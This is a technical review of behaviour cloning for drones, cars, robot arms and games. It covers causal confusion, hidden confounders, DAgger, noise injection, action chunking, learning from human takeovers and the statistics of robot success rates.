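*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) documents one such failure in detail. A simulated four-rotor drone had to fly through a forest, past three to six waypoints 10 to 40 metres apart, without crashing or running out of time. The training data was about 5.5 million frames from flights by a planning program that had a complete map of the trees. The network received colour and depth images from a front camera, information about the next waypoint, the drone's measured velocity, and the last velocity command it had sent. It was a flow policy that produced action chunks, but neither technique prevented the failure.

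On 5,000 held-out frames, the main cloned network chose the same type of manoeuvre as the demonstrator 98.0% of the time. Its median velocity error was 0.02 metres per second. But when it flew on its own, it completed none of 60 missions, crashing in 51.7% of them and running out of time in the rest. Two other cloned versions also completed none.

To find out what the network was using, Lee took a frame from the demonstrator's held-out flights and replaced one input with the same input from another frame. If the network relies on that input, its command should change. The demonstrator's velocities in two such frames differ by a median of 1.13 metres per second, which gives a sense of how large a change to expect. The table shows the median change in the network's command, in metres per second:

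| Network | Last command swapped | Measured velocity swapped | Image swapped | Waypoint swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cloned without the last command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| After one round of DAgger | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| After three rounds, without last command or velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The cloned network barely responded to a different view of the forest or a different destination. When it received the previous command from another frame, its output moved to within 0.31 metres per second of the velocity recorded for that frame. In the demonstrator's flights, the previous command is within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one, so repeating it fits the recordings almost perfectly. Without the previous command as an input, the network copied the measured velocity rather than relying on the view of the forest.

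Lee then tried DAgger, in which the network acts, the demonstrator supplies the actions it would take in the situations the network reached, and the network is retrained on all the data. After one round, the network completed 38 of 180 missions (21.1%), including 12 of the 60 that the cloned network had also flown. But the success rate fell to 12.8% after a second round, and four versions trained on three rounds reached 11.1% to 15.6%. Lee trained each version once, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

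Several of the three-round versions were meant to stop the copying. One hid the velocity and the last command in half of the training frames, and another trained more often on frames where the command changed. Both still followed the last command. The version without velocity or the last command as inputs responded to the image and the waypoint, as the table shows, but its agreement with the demonstrator's manoeuvres dropped to 78.3%, and it completed only 13.3% of missions.

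The network behaved differently in situations it reached by itself, so swapping inputs on the demonstrator's frames does not fully show which inputs it relies on. In those situations, the first-round network sometimes responded strongly to the image, but its velocity was still off by about 0.5 metres per second and, in nearly a quarter of frames, pointed more than 45 degrees away from the demonstrator's choice. Training on more of the demonstrator's answers did not reduce this error much.

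The largest improvement came from a hand-written safety program that remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and corrects dangerous commands. It raised the first-round network's success rate from 21.1% to 52.2% and cut crashes from 72.2% to 22.2% of missions, but timeouts rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. The network also received the corrected command as its next "last command" input, so if it copied that input, it copied a safer command.

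All of this took place in simulation. The cloned networks flew before Lee fixed a start-up problem, which may have contributed to some of their 60 failures. The problem could not have affected the swapping test, because that test used recorded frames.

### When nobody recorded the cause

The drone's demonstrator knew the position of every tree, including trees outside the camera's view. This hardly mattered on the demonstrator's own flights, where it chose a direction that the camera image didn't properly show in only 3.7% of frames. In the situations that the first DAgger network reached, the figure was 34%. The network's image in those situations often didn't show the reason for the demonstrator's choice, which may partly explain why more answers from the demonstrator helped so little.

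In causal confusion, the real cause of an action is among the inputs, but the network relies on something else. When the cause is missing from the inputs, the problem is different, and even unlimited data may not be enough. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a small example based on drone footage of a highway. The car in front brakes half the time. The driver behind can see its tail light and accelerates exactly when the car in front is not braking. The outcome is 1 if the driver's action suits the situation and 0 otherwise, so this driver always scores 1.

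The footage does not show the tail light. A network trained on it can learn only that drivers accelerate half the time, so it accelerates at random with probability ½. Its expected score is

½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

The first term covers accelerating when the car in front is not braking, and the second covers holding back when it is. The copy gets half the driver's score. A million more recordings would only give a more precise estimate of how often drivers accelerate.

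A hidden cause does no harm if it affects the outcome only through the action. In another version of the example, drivers accelerate 90% of the time because of their own random errors, and the outcome depends only on whether they accelerate. A copy that accelerates at random 90% of the time does exactly as well as the drivers.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that cloning can match the demonstrator's average result if nothing unrecorded affects both the action and what follows, and if the network's inputs include every recorded variable that the demonstrator responded to. Cloning can also match it despite a hidden common cause if, for each action, either the copy's later actions remove that action's influence on the outcome, or the network's inputs account for every other connection between the action and the outcome. In the highway example, a direct measurement of the front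 car's braking would be enough, even without the tail light.

These results assume that the network reproduces the recorded probabilities exactly, so they don't account for fitting errors that can grow over a rollout. Applying the results also requires knowing which variables affect which, and an engineer cannot confirm from the recording alone that nothing important is missing.

Recordings often contain a rough measurement of the hidden cause. For example, a doctor may act on how ill a patient is, while the records contain only vital signs and laboratory values. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) shows that cloning can then produce a biased policy if the measurements or the patients change between training and use.

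Suppose half the patients are severely ill, the doctor treats exactly those, and a monitor reads "high" for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. A network that treats patients with a high reading agrees with the doctor 90% of the time. In another hospital, a differently calibrated monitor still reads "high" for 90% of severe cases, but also for 60% of mild ones. The network then treats 60% of the patients who do not need treatment, and agreement drops to 65%. Training on more records from the original hospital would not change the network's rule.

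Bo and Ghassami propose a policy that chooses, for each reliably recorded situation, the action the demonstrator would take most often across the range of hidden conditions. They use the noisy measurements to estimate the policy, but the policy does not use them to choose actions, so a change in the monitor does not affect it. On partly simulated hospital data, it performed better than cloning when conditions changed. However, it cannot adjust to an individual patient's hidden condition, even when the monitor is working well. When nothing changes between training and use, ordinary cloning with the measurements is usually better.

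### A wrong cause or an unfamiliar situation?

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem has to do with causes. Spencer and colleagues (2021) attribute much of it to distribution shift caused by feedback from the network's own actions.

The brake-light example fits their account well. The combination "pedestrian ahead, light off" occurs in only one of the 1,000 recorded frames. A network that gets this case wrong does not brake, so the light stays off and the combination occurs in all 20 rollout frames with the pedestrian. On this view, the network makes an ordinary error in a rare situation, and its own actions then make that situation common.

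De Haan and colleagues agree that relying on the light would be harmless if rollouts looked like the recordings. Their paired experiments show that adding one input can ruin a copy. But both copies in each pair were exposed to feedback, so the experiments do not show that the problem would exist without feedback.

The accounts suggest different remedies. If the trouble is missing examples, then enough of the demonstrator's answers in the situations the network reaches should fix it, with no need to identify causes. This worked on MountainCar and Hopper, where DAgger eventually matched a network that had never received the previous action, although it needed hundreds of answers for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. De Haan and colleagues' search for the right inputs needed far fewer. Lee's drone is harder to explain with the feedback account, since three rounds of DAgger removed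 neither the copying nor most of the failures. But it is not a clean test, because the demonstrator's answers depended partly on trees that the camera could not see. Neither remedy is enough when a cause is entirely missing from the inputs.

### Do larger networks and more data help?

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, report that causal confusion lessens as networks and datasets grow. They began with a miniature brake-light task. The network receives two yes-or-no inputs, for an obstacle and for the brake light from the previous frame, along with three random numbers, and decides whether to brake. The researchers scored each network by

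c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network scores 2.2 if it brakes with probability 0.9 for the obstacle alone and 0.1 for the light alone, and −2.2 if those probabilities are reversed. Networks with more layers learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle, while a network with no hidden layer made no progress. Such a network can fit this task perfectly, so longer training should in principle find that solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how quickly networks learn the right cause than of whether they can learn it.

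Yue and colleagues then trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing video games. The networks received both the screen and the player's past actions. To test how much the networks relied on the screen, the researchers replaced about half of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the predicted action probabilities changed. Larger networks and larger datasets generally gave larger changes, but this trend broke down on the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames.

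This score measures reliance on images, which is only part of relying on the right cause. It can detect a network that repeats its past actions, but a network that brakes because of a dashboard light would also score well, since the light is in the image. The score also kept rising after the networks began to overfit, so a higher score does not always mean a better policy. Yue and colleagues recommend reading it with the held-out loss.

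How the networks played gives this some support. The same group had to hide past actions from its earlier game-playing network, but with more data and a separate component for choosing actions, keeping them made play more human-like. People who compared videos without knowing which network had made them preferred the larger networks. But larger networks may play better for many reasons, and the training data also included some moments, under 1% of the total, when a person had taken over from a stuck network.

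Codevilla and colleagues' warning that more data can make driving worse does not necessarily contradict this. They were concerned with logs that repeat the same few behaviours, while Yue and colleagues used a range of games and asked players to record only active play. Lee's drone dataset had 5.5 million frames from one kind of task, less than a fifth as many as the smallest dataset in the game study, and the network had about 18 million weights. Nobody has tested whether a much larger and more varied set of flights would have made that network respond to the trees.

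## What reduces these failures?

Skilled demonstrators rarely give examples of recovering from errors. Engineers can obtain these examples by disturbing the demonstrator during recording, altering the recording afterwards, or asking the demonstrator what to do in situations the network has reached. They can also give the network new observations less often, so that one error has fewer chances to cause another, or train the policy further with a reward once imitation has made it work some of the time.

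### Disturbing the demonstrator

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands during recording. If a disturbance moves a robot arm to the left of its intended path, the demonstrator steers it back, and the recording then includes a correction. The label is the action the demonstrator intended, without the disturbance.

The disturbances should resemble the finished network's errors, but nobody can measure those errors before there is data to train it. DART therefore works in rounds. It trains a network on a few demonstrations, compares the network's actions with the demonstrator's, and uses the differences to set the disturbances for the next demonstrations. For a single steering command, the variance of the disturbance is the average of (network's action − demonstrator's action)². Errors of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.4 give a variance of 0.075,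 or a typical disturbance of about 0.27. For a robot with many joints, DART also accounts for which joints tend to be wrong together. The engineer can scale the disturbances up if the network is likely to make larger errors on its own than on the recordings.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, with trained networks as demonstrators. It did about as well as DAgger, and on the two-legged Humanoid it needed a third of the computing time. While collecting the Humanoid data, the disturbances lowered the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the demonstrator normally did, which on a real robot could mean many falls.

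Four people taught a Toyota robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a bottle of mustard. Each person recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more with or without disturbances. The robot succeeded in 49% of tests after ordinary recording and 79% after recording with disturbances. Doubling the variance of the disturbances lowered the success rate to 72%, possibly because the operators found them too hard to correct.

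Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that a simpler method can work. It disturbs half of the demonstrations with random noise of a fixed size, equally in all directions. The network's squared distance from the demonstrator's path, summed over a run of T steps, is then at most a constant times T times its squared error on the recordings.

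This guarantee requires that the demonstrator keep the system stable, and that the system, the demonstrator and the network all respond smoothly to small changes. It allows the system to be unstable when left alone, the case in which Simchowitz and colleagues had shown that no method can avoid exponential growth in error using undisturbed recordings.

This remedy, unlike Simchowitz and colleagues' own, does not need demonstrations that spread out in every direction. The network's errors affect the system only through its actions, and so do the disturbances. The disturbances therefore push the system in the same directions as the errors would, and furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest. The network needs few examples in directions that actions can barely affect.

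Training on the intended commands and including undisturbed demonstrations both matter. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, networks that learned the disturbed commands instead failed badly. Undisturbed demonstrations matter because disturbances shift the whole run, so a recording made only with disturbances has too few examples from the normal path.

Zhang and colleagues found that noise of a fixed size did about as well as DART and DAgger on HalfCheetah and could do better on Humanoid. Laskey and colleagues had found that such noise worked poorly unless tuned. The amount of noise may explain the disagreement. Laskey and colleagues' untuned noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every joint command. One setting that Zhang and colleagues describe as sizeable changed each command by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. They accept that random disturbances may be unsuitable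 for very delicate robot work.

### Altering the recording afterwards

Random disturbances would be dangerous in traffic. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) instead altered recordings of real drives. Their network, built at the self-driving company Waymo, learned from about 60 days of continuous driving. It received drawings of the scene from above, which showed the road, traffic lights and planned route, with other road users as boxes. It produced a path for the next two seconds, which a separate controller turned into steering and acceleration.

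To create an example of a recovery, the software kept the start and end of a recorded path. At a point in the middle, it shifted the car by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve through the three points and discarded the curve if it was too sharp for a car. The second half of the curve leads back to the original path. Altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

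ALVINN's shifted images served the same purpose. The alteration was easier here because the software could redraw the scene from any position, which is much harder to do realistically with camera images.

Some altered paths hit another vehicle or left the road, and a network that only copied them would learn to do the same. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths and added penalties to the loss. One penalty measures how much the car's predicted position overlaps with other road users, and another measures how much it overlaps with areas outside the road. They also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the training examples, leaving only the penalties and a few other measures of the scene.

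In 20 simulated tests, the car approached a curve at various speeds, off-centre and pointing the wrong way. The network trained without altered paths never recovered. Adding altered paths to the training let it recover in half of the tests, those with lower starting speeds. The network trained with the full method recovered every time.

In another 20 tests, a parked car was in the way. Training on altered paths alone did not teach the network to avoid it, and networks trained with the penalties still collided about half the time when every training example included imitation. The full method collided in 10% of tests, some of which began too fast for any driver to avoid the car. It was less successful behind slow traffic, where it twice tried to pass too aggressively and touched the edge of the road.

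The purely imitating network had a lower error on held-out recordings than the full method, although it drove much worse. Bansal and colleagues ran the full method on a real car, which handled stop signs and turns. They said the method was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. It also needs a separate system to detect everything in the scene, and engineers have to write penalties for the mistakes they want to avoid.

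### Choosing several actions at once

An action chunk is a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out from one observation. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao et al., 2023) presents a method built around these chunks, called ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers). To record demonstrations, an operator moves two small arms by hand, and two robot arms follow. The network receives four camera images and the robot's joint positions, and predicts the joint positions that the operator would command over the next steps. The tasks take a person 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 steps at 50 steps a second. With chunks of 100 steps, the network has to predict only 4 to 7 chunks per task.

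Zhao and colleagues tested different chunk lengths on two simulated tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and fitting a peg into a socket in mid-air, using training recordings of both people and a scripted program. The average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, where the robot performed most of the task without new observations. Chunking also improved two other methods, so the benefit did not depend on the rest of ACT.

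On real robots, ACT opened a resealable plastic bag in 88% of 25 trials and inserted a battery into a remote control in 96%, after 50 demonstrations of each task. None of the four earlier methods completed either task once. ACT threaded a cable tie through a small loop in only 20% of trials, despite 100 demonstrations. The tie was black against a black table, so its exact position was hard to see in the camera images.

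ACT also uses a hidden code to represent differences between demonstrations. Removing it made almost no difference with the scripted recordings, but with human recordings the success rate fell from 35.3% to 2%. This drop is hard to reconcile with Datres and colleagues' calculation that ACT's default settings probably let the code carry too little information to separate strategies.

#### The cost of not looking

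A robot cannot react to anything new during a chunk. At 50 steps a second, a chunk of 100 steps lasts two seconds. If an object slips just after the chunk begins, the robot carries on as if the object were still in place.

ACT reduces this problem by predicting a new chunk at every step. Each moment then has several predictions, made at different times, and the robot carries out their weighted average. A prediction has weight e^(−m × i), where i is 0 for the oldest prediction and increases by 1 for each newer one. With m = 0.01 and 100 predictions, for example, the newest gets about 0.6% of the total weight. The robot therefore responds to new information smoothly but slowly. Averaging raised ACT's success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

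#### Why chunks can stop errors from growing

Zhao and colleagues attributed the benefit of predicting actions in chunks partly to the network making fewer decisions, and partly to the way chunks handle pauses in human demonstrations. An image taken during a pause does not show when the pause will end, so a network that chooses one action at a time may stay still indefinitely. A chunk can contain both the pause and the movement that follows.

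Zhang and colleagues found another reason, which applies even when the demonstrator never pauses. Suppose a machine's distance from the right path shrinks by 10% at each step without interference, but the network mistakenly adds 0.2 times the distance it observes. If the network observes the distance at every step, the distance is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 each time and grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

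Now suppose that the network plans 20 actions from one look, and wrongly expects the distance to shrink by 10% a step under its control. The actions it plans are 0.2, 0.18, 0.162 and so on, times the distance it saw. If that distance was 1, the distance after t steps is

0.9^t + t × 0.2 × 0.9^(t − 1)

The distance rises to 1.25 times its starting value after five steps but falls to 0.66 times after 20. After five 20-step chunks, or 100 steps, only 13% of the original distance is left. The network's model of the machine is wrong in the same way in both cases, but during a chunk the network gets no information about the deviation it is causing, so it cannot respond by making it worse. Chunks of five steps would be too short, because the distance would grow by a factor of 1.25 with each chunk, or about 80-fold over 100 steps.

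Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the chunks are long enough, the network's squared distance from the demonstrator's path is at most its squared error on the recordings times a constant that does not depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The theorem assumes that the system is stable without feedback, meaning that two runs with the same commands approach each other wherever they start. It also assumes that the network's planned actions would keep its own implied model of the system stable, even if that model is wrong.

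Many robot arms, including ACT's, roughly meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller pulls them towards the position the network commands. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and action chunks made its performance much worse.

Chunks also helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests on the simulated tool-hanging task. The demonstrator was a trained network that responded immediately to complete information about the scene, so the benefit could not have come from the delayed human reactions that Lazzati and colleagues measured. Those delays may add to the benefit when the recordings come from people. The robot had to carry out several of the predicted actions before looking again, because predicting a long chunk did not have the same effect on its own.

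### Asking about the network's own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects examples in the situations that the network reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues set out the procedure as a loop:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, combine the demonstrator π* and the current network π̂ᵢ. At each step, follow the demonstrator with probability βᵢ and the network otherwise.
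3. Let this combination act for T steps, in one or more runs.
4. Pair every situation it reaches with the action the demonstrator would take there, whichever of the two was in control.
5. Add these pairs to D and keep all the earlier ones.
6. Train the next network, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by ordinary behavioural cloning.
7. After N rounds, return the network that does best in validation.

With β₁ = 1, the demonstrator controls the whole first round, so the first trained network is an ordinary clone. The simplest version then sets β to zero. Other versions reduce it gradually, because most of the situations an early network reaches may be ones that a better network would never reach. Keeping the earlier data prevents the network from losing what it had already learned as it corrects its latest mistakes.

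#### The guarantee

DAgger is designed to keep the network's performance within uTε of the demonstrator's, where u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the demonstrator then takes over, T is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the network's error rate in the situations it reaches by acting on its own.

To see where the bound comes from, let J(t) be the expected cost when the network acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator for the rest. J(0) is the demonstrator's cost and J(T) is the network's. Going from J(t − 1) to J(t) changes who chooses the action at step t. The two choices differ with probability ε_t, and a different choice costs at most u more. Adding up the steps gives

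J(T) ≤ J(0) + u × (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = J(0) + uTε

Suppose a driver can undo any single wrong turn of the wheel within three steps, so u is 3. With 1,000 steps and one mistake in a thousand, the extra loss is at most 3, compared with 1,000 under the T²ε bound for ordinary cloning. If one wrong turn can put the van in a ditch for the rest of the run, u can be as high as 1,000 and the advantage disappears.

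Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the networks comes within a constant of this bound. In their theorem, ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so it stays high after any number of rounds if the policies cannot fit the demonstrator's answers. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which simple linear policies can have but neural networks generally do not.

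#### Racing and Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with linear policies on two video games. In one, Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering for images from a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off anywhere. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all very similar. After 5 rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

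In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to one. The cloned Mario often got stuck there, and more recordings did not help. DAgger collected examples from those places. After 20 rounds, its Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Letting the planner take some of the actions in early rounds raised the average slightly, to 3,030, perhaps because it got Mario unstuck and led to more varied examples.

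DAgger helped only slightly on a task where mistakes had little influence on later inputs. The task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, and each prediction affected only one of the inputs for the next letter. DAgger raised the proportion of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%.

DAgger is easiest to use when the demonstrator is a program, which can answer thousands of questions immediately. A person has to judge what they would do while something else controls the machine, which Laskey and colleagues describe as tedious. They also note that the network may lead a real robot into dangerous situations and that retraining after every round takes a lot of computing time.

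#### When is it worth asking?

Foster and colleagues question whether asking has a general advantage. With a deterministic demonstrator, one network for all steps and a reward at every step, the shortfall of log-loss cloning already grows only in proportion to T. For M candidate policies and n runs, DAgger's guarantee is proportional to

u × T × ln M / n

Even if the demonstrator can recover so quickly that u is 1, this guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. No method of querying the demonstrator can improve on it without further assumptions about the policies.

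Asking the expert to label situations the learner reaches, as DAgger does, can have an advantage over cloning if each time step needs its own policy. The cloning bound then grows with T², while DAgger's grows with uT. Here T is the number of time steps, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Foster and colleagues also suggest that asking could help by making the right policy easier to represent or by exploring useful situations.

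The objection also assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. The kart's linear policy almost certainly could not represent a person's steering exactly, so it had to make errors somewhere. DAgger gave more weight to the situations the kart encountered when the policy was driving. This may be why asking the demonstrator helped so much in the game even though the theory shows no general advantage.

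Undisturbed recordings may not be enough on an unstable system with continuous actions. Asking the demonstrator is one way to get the missing examples, but Zhang and colleagues showed that disturbing the demonstrator during a single round of recording can be enough if the system is smooth. They did not determine how much repeated rounds would add in practice.

Sriraman and colleagues showed that asking can also help correct for a demonstrator's slips. It helps much less when the answers depend on something the network cannot observe, such as trees outside a drone's camera view.

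### Learning from takeovers

An operator can also watch the robot and take control when it is about to fail. This is more natural than naming the right action while the network controls the robot, and it focuses the new data on situations that need correction. One established method, HG-DAgger, adds the recorded takeovers to the dataset and retrains the network, so the operator sees no improvement until retraining finishes.

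Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave the original robot model unchanged and train a small correcting module while the operator works. The robot's action is the sum of the two:

action = base model's action + correction

During a takeover, the base model continues to calculate what it would have done, and the module is trained to predict the difference between the operator's action and the base model's. Outside takeovers, the module trains on its own output, with a penalty that pulls its corrections towards zero.

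#### Why the module must not see the base action

It seems natural to show the module the action that it is supposed to correct. Guo and colleagues proved that this makes the problem equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. Let b be the base model's action and h the operator's, so the target is h − b. If b is one of the module's inputs, the module can calculate f − b, where f is its own prediction of h from the images. The robot's action is then

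b + (f − b) = f

The base model's action, b, has cancelled out. Suppose the base model would move the gripper 5 millimetres to the right and the operator moves it 3. A module that outputs 3 − b gives the correct answer of −2, but the gripper would also move 3 millimetres if b were 50. The proof shows that every cloned policy f corresponds to a module f − b with the same loss, so the best module in this case, added to the base model, gives the same policy as the best clone.

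The best clone could still be excellent under the theorem if the set of takeovers were very large. But a small module trained on a few hours of takeovers has much less data than the base model had, and it would have to learn the whole task.

Guo and colleagues therefore give the module the images, the robot's joint positions, the time and the length of the base model's proposed step, but not the step's direction. They tested this choice in a simulated task of sticking a soft thermal pad onto a target. The base model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding the module raised the success rate to 95.0%, but the rate fell to 40.0% when the module also received the full proposed step, including its direction. In many of the failures with this added input, the gripper hovered over the target and moved back and forth until time ran out.

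Operators slow down for fine corrections, so a module that copied their actions directly would slow the robot too. Guo and colleagues therefore take the path from the operator but the length of each step from the base model. Without this change, the module succeeded in 77.5% of attempts.

#### Plugs and sockets

The main test on a real robot was to insert three types of plug into a power strip. The base model was π0.5, a general robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, which Guo and colleagues had trained on five hours of demonstrations. Each method then received two more hours of human work, and the researchers tested it ten times with each plug:

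| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 with HG-DAgger | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
| HIL-SERL, with a reward | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
| π0.5 with the correcting module | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

The module succeeded in 16 of 30 trials, compared with 6 for HG-DAgger. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but with so few trials, the module's true success rate could be from about 36% to 70%. It still failed nearly half the time, so the robot was far from ready to work without an operator.

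Guo and colleagues also used takeovers with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that they could call but not train. After each takeover, a program adds the positions where the operator took control and returned it to the model's next prompt. After two or three takeovers for the same kind of failure, the model largely stopped failing that way. Its success rate at attaching a camera to a tripod in simulation rose from 0% to 50%. The model sets target positions for the gripper only occasionally, so this method cannot help with movements that need constant adjustment.

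### Adding a reward after imitation

Reinforcement learning is slow to start on a task such as inserting a plug, because a robot that moves at random almost never succeeds and earns a reward. If training starts from a cloned policy that succeeds once in ten attempts, the robot earns some rewards from the start. It can then learn from its own attempts which actions lead to success, including in situations that no demonstrator reached.

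Bansal and colleagues' penalties were a step in this direction, since they scored the predicted path directly instead of comparing it with the driver's. But the network trained only on recordings and never tried out its own actions. Bansal's team thought that merging into traffic, where other drivers react, might require reinforcement learning in a simulator. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers combined imitation with reinforcement learning for difficult driving situations.

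The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a method called RECAP. As Guo and colleagues describe it, RECAP uses advantage-conditioned reinforcement learning to train the whole robot model on demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own attempts. An action's advantage is the expected result after that action minus the normal expected result from the same situation. If a robot holding a plug in a certain position normally succeeds half the time, a movement that raises its chance of success to 70% has an advantage of +0.2, and one that lowers it to 30% has −0.2.

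Advantage-conditioned training gives the network an extra input alongside each recorded action, indicating the action's advantage, or how much better it was than expected. The network learns to reproduce good actions when this input is high and poor ones when it is low. When the robot works on its own, the input is set to high. This makes failed attempts useful for training, whereas ordinary cloning would copy their mistakes.

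Other methods use the reward to train a small correction and leave the base model unchanged. Guo and colleagues' survey of this work includes Policy Decorator, which limits the size of the correction, and RL Token, a 2026 method that penalises large departures from the base model's action. ResiP adjusts a diffusion policy's actions while a chunk is in progress, so the policy regains some of the ability to react that it loses by acting in chunks. Other 2026 methods include SOP, which trains one model on the experience of several robots, and RL-100, which improves diffusion policies through practice on real robots.

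All of these methods need a way to score the result. This may be simple when the reward depends only on whether a plug is in its socket, but such a reward scores a miss of one millimetre the same as any other failure. Practice on a real robot also takes time and supervision, and can damage equipment. In the socket test, HIL-SERL used demonstrations and a reward for success but succeeded in only one of 30 trials. But it did not start from π0.5, so the result does not show how much a reward would have improved a policy that could already do part of the task.

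## How well do such networks work in driving, robotics and games?

The quickest way to judge a cloned network is to measure its error on held-out demonstrations. This takes minutes on a computer, whereas a rollout requires a robot or car, someone to watch it, and time to reset everything afterwards. But a network with low error can still perform badly. The drone network that matched 98% of its demonstrator's manoeuvres completed no missions.

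### When the lowest error belongs to the worst robot

For each joint, a robot's low-level controller turns the network's target position into a force:

force = stiffness × (target − position) − damping × speed

The stiffness and damping that engineers choose change what the network has to predict. Suppose a joint at rest needs a force of 10. The target must be 0.05 ahead of the joint's position if the stiffness is 200, and 0.2 ahead if it is 50. A 10% error in that distance puts the force off by 1 in both cases, but the network's squared error is 16 times larger with the lower stiffness.

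Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, compared controller settings on six simulated tasks. For each setting, they calculated the targets that would reproduce the same recorded movements, so the training data differed only in its action labels. Soft, heavily damped controllers gave the highest success rates, although the networks trained for them had higher error on held-out data. The same setting did best on a real robot arm, where they collected 100 new demonstrations for each of four settings.

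Seo worked out why. If the targets for a single joint have random errors with variance σ², the joint's position eventually varies around the right path with variance

σ² × stiffness / (2 × damping)

Doubling the stiffness doubles this variance, and doubling the damping halves it. Seo then trained networks to move a can with a simulated arm, three for each setting:

| Controller | Held-out loss | Failed rollouts |
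|---|---|---|
| Soft, heavily damped | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, lightly damped | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest loss failed most. A failure here means that the joints strayed too far from the demonstrator's path, whether or not the can reached its place. Seo also changed each policy's action slightly and measured how far the arm moved as a result. Multiplying the square of that response by the network's error near its own rollouts ranked all four settings correctly, but it requires running the robot.

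#### Choosing between networks with the same controller

In one experiment, lower held-out error went with more success on a real robot arm for each kind of policy, but this link disappeared among networks trained on the same demonstrations. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of one task, and ran every finished network on the arm. A follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), compared the success rates with held-out error. It found that the error also followed the number of demonstrations almost perfectly, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

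Held-out error could therefore confirm that 100 demonstrations were better than 25, but not show which of several networks trained on the same 100 to use. The amount of data may also explain some of the more encouraging reports. *HandMimicX* (2026) reports that a project called EgoScale found that error in predicting hand movements fell steadily as the amount of human video grew, and that this error correlated strongly with performance on real robots. Adding video could have improved both the predictions and the robots' performance.

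### How many trials does a success rate need?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate, the share it would achieve over endless attempts, could be well above or below 80%. A common way to find the plausible range is the Wilson interval, which keeps every true rate p that satisfies

|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 10)

The factor 1.96 makes such intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The right-hand side equals the distance from p to 0.8 at p = 0.49, where both are 0.31, and at p = 0.943, where both are 0.143. The interval therefore runs from 49% to 94%, which matches a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). With 80 successes in 100 attempts, it narrows to between 71% and 87%.

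Even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a robot's true success rate uncertain. *Physical AI* gives 83.2% as the lower limit, because a robot with that true rate has a 2.5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real rollouts. It also repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 attempts per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than ten points, but that seems too few, because both rates are uncertain. If two policies each succeed about half the time and are tested 100 times each, their measured success rates must differ by about 14 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance.

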